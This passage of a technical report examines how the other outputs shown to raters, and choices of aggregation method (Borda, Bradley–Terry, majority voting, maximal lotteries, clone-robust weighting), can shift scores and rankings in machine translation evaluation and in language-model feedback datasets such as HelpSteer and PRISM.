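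Knowles picked this case because it was dramatic, and the competition was unusual in including several human translations. But the problem also affected the 2020 Chinese-to-English competition, which had nearly twice as many judgements per system. WMT had announced that VolcTrans was significantly better than every other system in that competition. As Knowles reduced the human scores, VolcTrans moved down the ranking and was no longer in a group of its own.

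Many of the other reversals involved two systems that were already close, and Knowles counted any change of order. WMT also divides systems into groups separated by statistically significant differences. Deleting the human translations changed these groups in 12 of the 25 document rankings but in only one of the 21 sentence rankings.

The simulation leaves out any change in how annotators score. Annotators who had never read the human translations might have scored the other systems more generously, which could have reduced or increased the number of reversals. WMT's organisers had written that judges "calibrate" their use of the scale to the quality they generally see. They expected the effect to average out if every batch contained every system, but batches of documents usually didn't.

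### The protocols of 2025 and 2026

WMT has since changed how annotators reach a score. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025), professional annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for all but two of the language pairs that people judged. They highlighted the errors in a translation, marked each as minor or major, and then gave the translation a score from 0 to 100. For the other two pairs, WMT used a more detailed method in which annotators also classify each error by type.

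Looking for errors first gives annotators a basis for scoring besides other translations. But ESA shows one translation at a time, so annotators still have to remember how they scored earlier ones. The guidelines, reproduced in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), say that the relative order of scores matters and that better translations must get higher scores.

WMT (2026) planned to show annotators competing translations together in 2026, and a WMT (2026) page for a related task calls this method contrastive ESA. In the method, designed by Zouhar and colleagues, an annotator sees several translations of the same document on one screen, marks the errors in each, and scores each from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Each part of the scale has a written description. For example, a score from 65 to 80 means that the translation is mostly natural and needs only light proofreading.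 *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 annotation items and 48 systems in the data that WMT released from the 2026 campaign.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend ranking systems by plain averages. If WMT does so, the instability that Knowles found will disappear. Annotators may still differ in strictness, but an annotator who scores three translations on the same screen is likely to be about equally strict with all of them, so correcting for strictness afterwards is less important.

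Plain averages don't remove any influence that neighbouring translations had on the annotator. Zouhar and colleagues rely on random assignment of systems to screens to even this out. However, WMT (2026) also planned to show weaker systems less often as the campaign went on, so strong systems would increasingly appear beside other strong systems. Whether this distorts the ranking depends on how much annotators react to what else is on the screen.

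### Language models' translations scored alone or together

Zouhar and colleagues measured this reaction in an experiment with ten translations of each of 97 passages from English to Japanese. Most of the ten versions came from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and one came from a professional translator. Other professional translators scored the versions, with one to four on each screen. The researchers averaged the scores without normalising them. The table shows the averages for seven of the versions, ordered by their scores when three were on the screen.

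| | Alone | Two on screen | Three on screen | Four on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Human translator | 75.5 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude 4 | 76.1 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 78.4 |
| Command A | 76.5 | 82.2 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 70.9 | 77.7 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| Online-B | 72.4 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Laniqo | 58.0 | 68.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |

All ten versions scored higher when shown alongside others than when shown alone. Scores rose by an average of about seven points with two translations on the screen and four points with three or four. The gap between Gemini and Laniqo, the weakest system, shrank from 22 points to between 16 and 19. It would have widened if annotators had spread their scores for each screen over the whole scale.

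The higher scores may partly reflect less thorough checking. Annotators spent about 78 seconds on each translation when they saw one at a time, and marked an average of 1.9 errors. When they saw several, they spent 54 to 59 seconds on each and marked 1.3 to 1.6 errors. Zouhar and colleagues had expected annotators to mark more errors when they saw several translations, since an error in one can draw attention to the same error in another. But two annotators who scored the same translation agreed more closely when three were on the screen, so the extra errors marked in single translations may not have been real.

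The order changed in a few places. The human translation rose from fifth when annotators saw each version alone to third when they saw three or four together, passing Command A and Claude. Mistral Medium also moved ahead of Online-B. Zouhar and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, and each annotator judged a given document in only one format, so some of the changes may be due to chance or to differences between annotators.

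They also checked whether a translation's score depended on how good the other translations on the screen were. The same system had appeared alongside different systems on different screens, and it scored about half a point lower when the others were stronger. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on how many translations were on the screen and how the researchers measured the strength of the others. Range–frequency theory predicts an effect in this direction, but the effect is tiny compared with the full point out of five that some voices lost in the speech tests.

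The design probably makes the influence of other translations look smaller than it is. Each annotator saw every version of a document, spread over several screens, and could go back to change earlier scores. An annotator could therefore still give a translation shown beside weak ones a lower score because a strong one had appeared on the previous screen. The written descriptions and the translators' professional experience may also have steadied the scores.

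If one translation lowered the scores of all the others on the screen by the same amount, the order of those others wouldn't change. Zouhar and colleagues don't report whether a translation changed the gap between two others shown with it. Their published data might allow a check, since the same two systems sometimes appear on screen with different third systems.

Ratings of chatbot answers could depend more on the other answers shown than ratings of translations do. A translator can check each version against the original text, but two good answers to a request for advice may differ in length, tone and content, and raters may have no agreed list of errors to look for. Zouhar and colleagues observe that evaluators outside translation mostly ask people to choose between outputs instead of scoring each one. Projects that rate chatbots therefore have fewer chances to notice the problem.

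None of these experiments added a third response to a pair and measured whether the first two switched order. A direct test would randomly assign raters to see either responses A and B or responses A, B and C, then compare the gap between A and B in the two groups. This might need many raters, because raters can disagree widely. In the contrastive format, two professionals who scored the same translation differed by 17 to 19 points on average. If chatbot raters disagree as much, detecting a half-point change in a response's average score would take about 14,000 to 18,000 ratings in each group, while detecting a five-point change would take fewer than 200. A small study that found no effect could therefore rule out a large effect, but not one as small as the effect in the translation experiment.

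The table below separates the changes in scores from the changes in order.

| Experiment | What changed | Effect on scores | Effect on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Maguer and colleagues | Newer voices joined older ones | Older voices lost a full point out of 5 | None among the older voices |
| Cooper and Yamagishi | Weaker voices left the test | Some voices lost up to 1.28 points out of 5 | Changes only where the original difference was not significant |
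| Lechler and Balić | A better anchor replaced a poor one | Codecs scored lower | Two codecs changed places, for unknown reasons |
| Knowles | Simulated removal of human, best or worst translations | Original scores fixed, standard scores changed | Frequent changes in document rankings, often between close systems |
| Zouhar and colleagues, number on screen | Two to four translations instead of one | Average rise of 4 to 7 points out of 100 | A few changes, possibly due to chance |
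| Zouhar and colleagues, quality of neighbours | Stronger translations on the same screen | Average fall of about half a point out of 100 | Not reported |

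## Comparison sets and score processing in language-model feedback datasets

A large feedback dataset that NVIDIA released in 2025 contains only comparisons between two chatbot responses, with no score for either. Earlier datasets used rankings, separate scores or both. The other responses shown to a rater can affect the data differently under each design.

### From rankings to scores and back to comparisons

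*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, most of them written by earlier versions of the model. Each ranking produced between six and 36 pairs of responses, and the reward model was trained on all of them. Training depended only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair, so adding the same amount to every reward would not have affected it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point so that answers written by the contractors averaged 0. Contractors also scored responses from 1 to 7 for overall quality, but OpenAI used these scores to evaluate finished models, not to train the reward model.

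Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) collected scores instead of comparisons for *HelpSteer*. A single model wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. Contractors scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, independently of the other responses. One reason was cost, because doubling the responses per prompt doubles the number of scores but roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. The team then trained a model to predict the scores. This works only if a 3 means much the same on every prompt, so contractors received written criteria for each score and had to pass a test on 35 sample responses.

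The next version, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), made the scores less independent. It collected two responses per prompt, always from different sources, and had each annotator score one straight after the other. This was meant to let the comparison influence how annotators used the scale, so that a much better response would get a much higher score.

Helpfulness scores were more spread out in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, with a standard deviation of 1.27 compared with 0.98. But HelpSteer2's responses also came from a wider range of models, so they may simply have differed more in quality.

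Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the HelpSteer2 scores, as before. They also used the scores to label pairs of responses for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. The response with the higher helpfulness score became the preferred one. They dropped pairs with equal scores, which made up more than a quarter of the training data.

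After scoring the two responses, the annotators had also compared them directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these comparisons. Annotators rated one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and could not declare a tie. Their choices correlated closely with the differences in helpfulness scores (0.90), perhaps partly because they had just given those scores. Yet when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a preference that the five-step scale was too coarse to record.

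*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains only comparisons. It covers 40,476 pairs of responses, each pair written by two of 17 models. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team averaged the three judgements that agreed most, rounded the result, and left pairs with a result of 0 out of reward-model training.

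Raters can differ in how widely they spread their judgements, even when they compare responses instead of scoring them. Annotators hired through Scale AI tended to choose "better", while those hired through Translated more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts given to Translated's annotators were easier. The difference would matter to a developer using the best-performing training method in HelpSteer2-Preference, which gives a "much better" judgement three times the weight of a "slightly better" one.

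Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the scores in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to study how people around the world disagree about chatbots, and how strongly. In late 2023, 1,396 people held conversations with 21 models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, and up to four models drawn at random answered it on the same screen. The participant then rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that participants wouldn't anchor on numbers from earlier conversations. They could still see the other answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) has since used the dataset to study fitting models to individual users.

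| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Judgement | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 4 to 9 | Ranking, plus quality scores from 1 to 7 | Pairs for a reward model |
| HelpSteer, 2023 | 4 | Independent scores from 0 to 4 | Raw scores |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | 2 | Scores from 0 to 4 in succession, then a comparison | Raw scores or pairs |
| PRISM, 2024 | Up to 4, later 2 | Slider with hidden scores from 1 to 100 | Pairs for ranking models |
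| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 2 | Comparison from −3 to 3 | Pairs for a reward model |

### Why shifts matter on incomplete ballots

None of these datasets contains judgments of all its models from every rater. The average PRISM participant rated 14 of the 21 models, in groups of up to four and on several prompts. Two models' average scores therefore come largely from different comparison sets.

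Suppose that a response's score equals its true worth minus half the amount by which the average worth of the other responses in the set exceeds 50. If that average is below 50, the score is higher than the response's true worth. Response A is worth 60 and response B is worth 65. If a rater sees both beside a third response worth 40, A scores 58.75 and B scores 65. If the third response is worth 90, A scores 46.25 and B scores 52.5. Both scores are 12.5 points lower, so B is still 6.25 points ahead.

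A and B may instead appear in different sets. If the other responses in A's set average 30, A scores 70, which is 10 points more than it is worth. If the other responses in B's set average 80, B scores 50, which is 15 points less than it is worth. A is then 20 points ahead, although it is worth five points less than B. The shifts don't cancel because no rater's shift applies to both responses.

On complete ballots, where every rater scores every response, a change of scale could reverse two averages only if raters disagreed about which response was better and the change rescaled their scores by different factors. On incomplete ballots, the averages could reverse even if every rater in the example agreed that B is better and followed the same rule. Adding a thousand raters to each set wouldn't correct the reversal, because they would all make the same error.

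The example uses an invented effect size, with raters subtracting half of the companions' excess over 50, but A would overtake B at any fraction above a tenth. In the translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, stronger neighbours lowered a score by about half a point out of 100, enough to reverse only very close results. Some synthetic voices, by contrast, lost more than one point out of five when listeners heard them only beside other good ones.

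### Pooled scores, normalised scores and pairs

An analyst who has only the scores can process them in several ways. Suppose the two responses shown with A are worth 30 each and the two shown with B are worth 80 each. Under the same rule, the responses shown with A score 32.5 each and those shown with B score 68.75 each.

| Use of the scores | A | B | Dependence removed | Dependence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
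| Raw scores | 70 | 50 | None | None |
| Score minus the rater's average (one rater for both sets) | +16.25 | −3.75 | The rater's usual strictness | Which responses the rater received |
| Score minus the set's average | +25 | −12.5 | Any shift shared by the set | Quality of the companions, even on an absolute scale |
| Pairs within each set | Wins both | Loses both | Any shift or stretch shared by the set | Strength of the opponents |

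All four put A ahead, for different reasons. Raw scores keep every difference in how raters use the scale. If raters had an absolute scale, raw scores would correctly put B ahead, and so would subtracting the rater's average, provided a single rater judged both sets.

Subtracting each set's average makes the error worse here, increasing A's lead from 20 points to 37.5. Even if raters had reported the true worths, A would be 20 points above its set's average and B would be 10 points below its own. Knowles found the same problem in WMT's standard scores, which WMT calculated from batches of unequal quality.

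Subtracting a rater's average over many sets corrects for strictness without forcing every set to have the same average. But if one rater judges both sets, this lowers A and B by the same amount, so the 20-point gap remains. If each rater judges only one set, subtracting the rater's average is the same as subtracting the set's average.

Kirk and colleagues point out that a participant may give low scores partly because the models serve their community badly, and not just because the participant is strict. In that case, normalising the scores would erase a real complaint.

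Ranking the models in PRISM by raw scores and by normalised scores gave almost the same order, and other methods of combining the ratings mostly moved models in the middle of the table. This agreement does not show that participants used an absolute scale. Because the software assigned models at random, strict raters and strong companion responses affected all models about equally, so raw and normalised averages could agree even if the other responses shown had a large effect on individual scores.

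Converting each set's scores into pairwise comparisons removes the effect of any shift or stretch that applies to the whole set, but treating small differences as ties can bring back some of the influence of the other responses shown. Kirk and colleagues recommend counting scores within five to ten points of each other as a tie, because the slider is imprecise. With a five-point threshold, a response that beats another by six points wins the comparison. If a terrible fourth response leads the participant to score the others closer together, that gap could shrink to four points, and the win would become a tie.

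Like rankings, pairwise comparisons don't record the overall quality of a set. In the example, A and B are never compared with each other, so their win counts depend on which responses each was compared with. A ranking method can adjust for the quality of those responses if enough other comparisons connect the two sets.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry reward model, which is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, can't guarantee that rewards are comparable between prompts. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 10 from the reward of every response to another wouldn't change how well the model predicts the training pairs. A response with a reward of 4 on one prompt may therefore be no better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. They argue that a model trained to predict scores avoids this problem, because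 a 4 is always better than a 2.

That argument depends on annotators keeping their scales fixed between prompts. If one annotator gives a decent answer a 3 beside a terrible one, and another gives an equally decent answer a 2 beside a superb one, a model trained on the raw scores is trained as if the first answer were better. Pairs avoid this error but don't show how quality compares across prompts, so a developer has to judge which problem is worse.

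Benchmark results don't settle whether scores or comparisons are better for training reward models. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same responses using both kinds of feedback. The best model trained on scores got 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best trained from scratch on comparisons got 92.7%. But RewardBench tests only whether a model can identify the better of two responses to the same prompt. A reward model could add the same wrong amount to the score of every response to a prompt without lowering its benchmark result. Wang and colleagues also report that pairs made from HelpSteer2's scores worked less well in early tests than pairs that annotators had compared directly. They attribute this to the different expectations that the two tasks create.

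In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), training on comparisons between responses to different prompts produced better reward models than training on comparisons within a prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. However, the judgements came from an existing reward model instead of human raters. It scored each response separately, so the other responses could not affect its scores. Human raters might be worse at comparing responses to different prompts, such as a poem and an answer to a tax question.

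### When random companions are enough

Assigning companions at random spreads strong and weak ones evenly across models. In PRISM, the software drew four of the 21 models for each opening prompt. Under the invented rule, each model's average score would depend on the average worth of the other 20. The best model would have slightly weaker companions than the others, since it is never its own companion, but this would widen a five-point gap between two models only to about 5.1 points and couldn't reverse their order.

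This holds only on average, and chance still matters in small samples. If the quality of responses has a standard deviation of 24 points, the random choice of accompanying responses would typically move a model's average by about 0.2 points with PRISM's roughly 1,430 opening ratings per model. With ratings from only 100 participants, it would move the average by about 0.7 points, and with ten participants by more than 2. Averaging doesn't reduce this error for a single response, because PRISM's participants usually rated a given response only once, beside one particular group of other responses. A reward model trained on raw scores has to average out these errors over many similar responses.

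The selection of models must also stay random until the rater sees the responses. When a model failed or took longer than 30 seconds in PRISM, the software left it out without drawing a replacement. Scattered failures would do less harm than a long outage affecting many models at once. All nine open models ran through one service, Hugging Face. If it had failed for an afternoon, participants would have rated the commercial models only beside one another, so the commercial models would have appeared, on average, with a different mix of models than the open ones did.

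Random assignment also makes comparisons fair only within the current pool of models. If the organisers replace ten weak models with ten strong ones, the remaining models will be shown alongside stronger ones, and their new scores may fall. Pooling old and new scores would then favour models rated mostly before the change. The order of the remaining models could also reverse, as in the earlier spoiler example.

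Developers often have good reason not to choose at random which responses are shown together. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which contractors judge responses from the current best model, the developer trains a better one, and the cycle repeats. Each response would then be compared mainly with others from models of similar strength. If raters scored each response relative to the others shown, the raw scores would understate the progress between early and late models. Comparisons within each set would avoid this distortion, but they would show the progress only if some sets included responses from both early and late models.

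PRISM also contains non-random comparison sets. After the opening prompt, the conversation continued with whichever model the participant had rated highest, with ties broken at random. On each later turn, the participant rated two responses from that model. These later turns account for about 38,000 of the dataset's 68,000 rated responses.

A model's later scores come only from conversations in which it won the opening round. If a mediocre model won only on prompts about recipes, its average would reflect the prompts it handled best. Conversations that participants chose to continue longer also contribute more ratings.

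The other response shown also changes, because each response now appears beside another from the same model. The invented rule would give a model's responses 65 if they were all worth 80 and 40 if they were all worth 30, so the gap between two such models would be 25 points instead of 50.

Kirk and colleagues found that scores rose after the opening turn and that the range within each turn narrowed. They had expected both changes, because the later turns showed two responses from the participant's favourite model, and these were usually similar. The selection of a favourite could by itself explain the higher scores, so the pattern isn't evidence that participants used a relative scale. They ranked the models using only the opening turns.

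Later turns can also affect opening scores through normalisation. If an analyst subtracts each participant's average over all turns, people who held long conversations will tend to have higher averages, because more of their ratings are for a model they liked. Their opening scores will then look lower than those of people who stopped early. Calculating the average from opening scores alone avoids this.

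PRISM chose the models for each opening turn at random, so its data could also show how much the other responses shown affect a response's rating. Kirk and colleagues tested how features of a response, such as its length, were related to its score in about 30,000 opening ratings. Refusals scored about nine points lower than other responses when the other features were held equal. A researcher could add the strength of the other models shown to this analysis, measured by how well they did in other conversations. If responses scored lower when shown with stronger models, participants would be rating on a relative scale, or learning from the better answers what was possible.

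Testing for changes of order would be harder. Each pair of models appeared together in about 200 opening sets on average. That might be enough to compare strong companions with weak ones across all pairs combined, but it would be far too few to identify a particular model as a spoiler for a particular pair.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

PRISM participants sometimes rated an identical response to an identical prompt more than once. Kirk and colleagues found that these scores were usually close, with a median difference of one point. The mean difference was 5.8 points because a minority of the differences were large.

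Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined that minority and found 44 cases in which a participant's scores for the same response from the same model differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion on the question. They attributed another 14 to preferences that participants had formed on the spot, such as a view on whether a neutral answer about the musician Kanye West was balanced or evasive.

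Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the PluriHarms dataset, for which 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed in 18.6% of cases.

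According to their abstract, this filtering changed average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. In the detailed results, however, the 13.19-point difference is between the more consistent half of annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much.

Part of the gap may come from how inconsistency was measured. An annotator who gives almost every dangerous prompt a score near 100 will rarely give two similar prompts very different scores, so they will look consistent and also have a high average. This would make inconsistent annotators seem more lenient even if carelessness had nothing to do with leniency.

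The filtering changed whose ratings counted. A spoiler changes the result when the same people judge a different set of options, so the changed verdicts don't show that PluriHarms contains spoilers. Annotators also scored prompts rather than competing responses, and each verdict concerned a single prompt. Removing any group with unusually low harm ratings could change close verdicts, even if every annotator used an absolute scale.

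The repeated PRISM ratings are more relevant, because the participant may have seen different other responses each time. A plain "Hi there! How can I help you today?" might get a middling score beside three similar greetings and a high score beside three garbled ones. Some of what Ghafouri and colleagues classify as non-attitudes could therefore result from participants scoring each response relative to the others shown. A researcher could check whether the lower score tended to come from the set where the other responses were stronger, again judging their strength from other conversations. The participant's own scores for those responses would be unreliable, since someone in a bad mood may mark down everything on the screen.

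## Whether rankings and pairwise choices avoid the problem

A ranking records only the order of the responses, so it doesn't depend on how high or how widely a rater tends to score. An analyst who uses rankings therefore doesn't need to assume that a point means the same thing to every rater, or to the same rater on different days.

In the earlier example of three raters who all found C worthless, scaling each ballot from 0 to 1 made B win with C in the set and A win without it. If the raters rank the responses instead, all three put C last, and A beats B by two ballots to one whether or not C is included. When Le Maguer and colleagues played older synthetic voices beside newer ones, the older voices' scores fell by a full point out of five, but their order stayed the same. A test that recorded only that order would have given the same result with or without the newer voices.

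A third response can change a rater's mind, for example by revealing an error in B, and rankings can't prevent this. It can also change a ranked result even when no rater's opinions change.

### A loser that decides between the leaders

Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so majority voting on each pair puts A first. The *Borda count* instead gives points for position, which here means two for first place, one for second and none for last.

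| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters with the order A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two raters with the order B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins by 7 points to 6. If the project deletes C, a first place earns one point and a last place earns none, and A wins by 3 to 2.

C has this effect because two raters place it between A and B. On a Borda ballot, the gap between two responses grows by one point for each response ranked between them. The three raters who prefer A put nothing between A and B, so each gives A a one-point lead, while the other two put C there, so each gives B a two-point lead. Scores can produce the same reversal, because when a rater's scores depend only on rank (the w = 0 case of range–frequency theory), adding them up is a Borda count.

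B is a defensible winner, since nobody puts it last and two of the five put A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, say the Borda count favours compromises that most people find acceptable, and note the usual complaint that it rewards blandness. A two-place gap may also indicate a stronger preference, much as supporters of relative utilitarianism say that C helps to measure the gap between A and B. But the size of that gap depends on which responses the project included. A different response that the first three raters placed between A and B would have widened A's lead instead.

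In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested the same five-rater example in a full training process, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. They generated 2,048 pairwise choices from these preferences, trained a reward model on the choices, and used it to train a small language model to name its favourite colour. The trained model almost always answered blue when the choices covered only blue and red, but almost always answered red when they also included green.

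This experiment used simulated raters and single-word responses. Developers also usually penalise a chatbot for moving far from its starting point, which would make the switch less complete.

### Why Bradley–Terry gives the same answer

Nobody in the colour experiment counted Borda points. The reward model used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response x a reward r(x) and sets the probability that A beats B at

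e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Five raters each judging three pairs make 15 choices, and in the best fit the strengths (e^r) of A, B and C are in the ratio 3.46 to 4.69 to 1.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first response | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
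| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model puts B first and predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although only 40% of the raters prefer B to A. No three strengths can match all three percentages, so the fit matches each response's total number of wins, which is its Borda score: six for A, seven for B and two for C.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda counts if the project picks pairs uniformly at random and the model can give each response any reward. This is because, at the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual one, and a higher reward means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

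The choice of pairs can therefore change the winner even when the five raters' preferences stay the same. If the project shows A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted model puts A first, because the direct result then counts for more than the results against C.

This can't happen if one set of strengths fits every pair. Every comparison then helps estimate the same strengths, so the choice of pairs affects only how quickly the estimates settle. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated such a case with 100 items, each with one true value. A method that kept choosing informative pairs used fewer than 2,500 comparisons, and Bradley–Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. The simulation did not include raters with different values. With raters like the five above,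 a method that favours close pairs could need fewer comparisons but produce a different winner.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is. If hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every response, and that noise has any ordinary shape, Bradley–Terry puts the responses in the same order as raters' average opinions would. The two orders can differ when different groups of raters favour different responses.

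The raters' instructions can be hidden context too. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half of the comparisons record which response was more helpful and half which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained on both halves did so 25.1% of the time.

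They also trained a model that estimates a spread of rewards for each response instead of a single number. The response explained 89% of the variation in rewards when the model was trained on the helpfulness half of the data and 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness half, but 53% when it was trained on both. A project could treat a drop like this as a warning that one set of strengths doesn't fit its raters.

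Reward models used in practice can also fail where a Borda count can't. They calculate every reward from shared features of the responses, so a comparison between two responses affects the rewards of others. Suppose a crude reward model can use only length, and every rater prefers a 50-word response to a 60-word one. Trained on this pair alone, the model learns that shorter is better. If the project adds a 10-word response that everyone puts last, raters prefer the longer response in two of the three pairs. The model now learns that longer is better and puts the 60-word response first.

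The third response has reversed a unanimous preference. If every rater had rated every response, no change in how they used the scale could have reversed that preference in the average ratings. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that reward models built as weighted sums of features can reverse unanimous preferences. They also report later work that extends the result to richer models. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common.

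### Deciding each pair by majority

An analyst who has several judgements of each pair can take a majority vote on each pair before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI projects reduce their labels to majority votes in this way. Bradley–Terry then ranks responses by how many pairs they win, a method called the *Copeland rule*. With the five raters, A wins both of its pairs, B wins one and C wins none. A stays first with or without C, but a 3–2 result counts as much as a 5–0 one.

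Majority preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In another of their colour experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated three people whose combined preferences formed such a cycle. The model trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model settled on one colour, green, although nothing in the preferences favoured it.

One proposed alternative is a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities for choosing among the responses such that no other set would, on average, win a majority vote against it. A response that beats every other one gets a probability of 1. If three responses beat each other in a perfectly balanced circle, each gets one third. A model trained to approximate a maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time in the circular case, and stayed with blue in the five-rater example whether or not green was included.

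But a third response can still change the result of a maximal lottery. In the circular case, A and B are equally likely to be chosen while C is available. If C is removed, A is chosen with probability 1 because it beats B.

### An assumption about how raters choose

Bradley–Terry and its extension to longer lists make their own independence assumption, also called IIA, which is about raters' choices rather than the collective order that Arrow's condition concerns. They assume that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is available.

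Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate this with guesses at a person's favourite pet. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a chatbot with a reward model.) If half of people choose "dog" over "cat", the ratio of "dog" to "cat" choices is one to one. Adding "feline" as a third guess should leave "dog" with half of the choices and split the rest between "cat" and "feline". A model that keeps the ratios fixed predicts one third for each.

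The assumption causes problems when raters pick a favourite from more than two responses. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", using short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions that made it favour informative answers about 70% of the time.

When each set contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each set contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model did worse than guessing. GPT-4 answers still won about 70% of the time, but that was split among three answers, so each won about 23% of the time while the GPT-3.5 answer won 30%. In a model that keeps the ratios fixed, this counts as evidence that the GPT-3.5 answer is better.

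Xu and colleagues used one prompt and no human raters. They say the flaw is "not pronounced" when a reward model learns from pairs. A full ranking of the four answers would also avoid it, because a rater who likes informative answers would put the other three above the short one, and each of the resulting pairs would favour GPT-4.

Some other training methods go wrong even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which Xu and colleagues examine, treats the probability that a chatbot writes a response as the response's strength. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the chatbot can express in ten ways, and 40% prefer one it can express in a hundred. To match the pairwise choices, each wording of the first idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. The chatbot then expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that this would favour long answers,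 which can be worded in more ways.

### Near-duplicate responses

In the five-rater example, every rater ranks C directly below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse copy of B. Chatbots often produce such copies by giving the same answer in different words.

Adding a near-copy of a losing response can also change the order of two others. In this invented example, B beats A in 60% of comparisons, A beats C in 80%, and B beats C in 65%. The table shows each response's average win rate, first without and then with a near-copy of C that gets the same results against A and B.

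| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One version of C | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Two versions of C | 66.7% | 63.3% |

C loses to both A and B, but A does better against C than B does, so adding a copy of C counts those results twice and puts A ahead of B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for every pair would also reverse the order, even though the copy adds no information about what raters want.

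In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard Bradley–Terry training doesn't meet a requirement they call *robustness to approximate clones*. Under this requirement, a near-copy of a response should receive almost the same reward as the original, and adding it should barely change the rewards of the other responses.

In their experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three kinds of raters, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. Reward models trained on the original descriptions gave the highest average reward to those about romance. When the researchers added near-copies, descriptions about art got the highest average reward instead. Each description appeared in only one comparison, as often happens in real projects, so the problem doesn't depend on raters seeing the same text repeatedly.

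Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common near-copies are in real datasets. They point out that ordinary answers to such a prompt may mix the three topics instead of falling into separate groups. The effect of the copies also depends on how the raters disagree.

The proposed remedy gives less weight to comparisons involving responses that resemble many others. A response's weight is the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other in the dataset. For example, if three responses sit at corners of a square, one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy of that response gives the two a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. In the Paris experiment, this weighting kept the average rewards for the three topics roughly the same.

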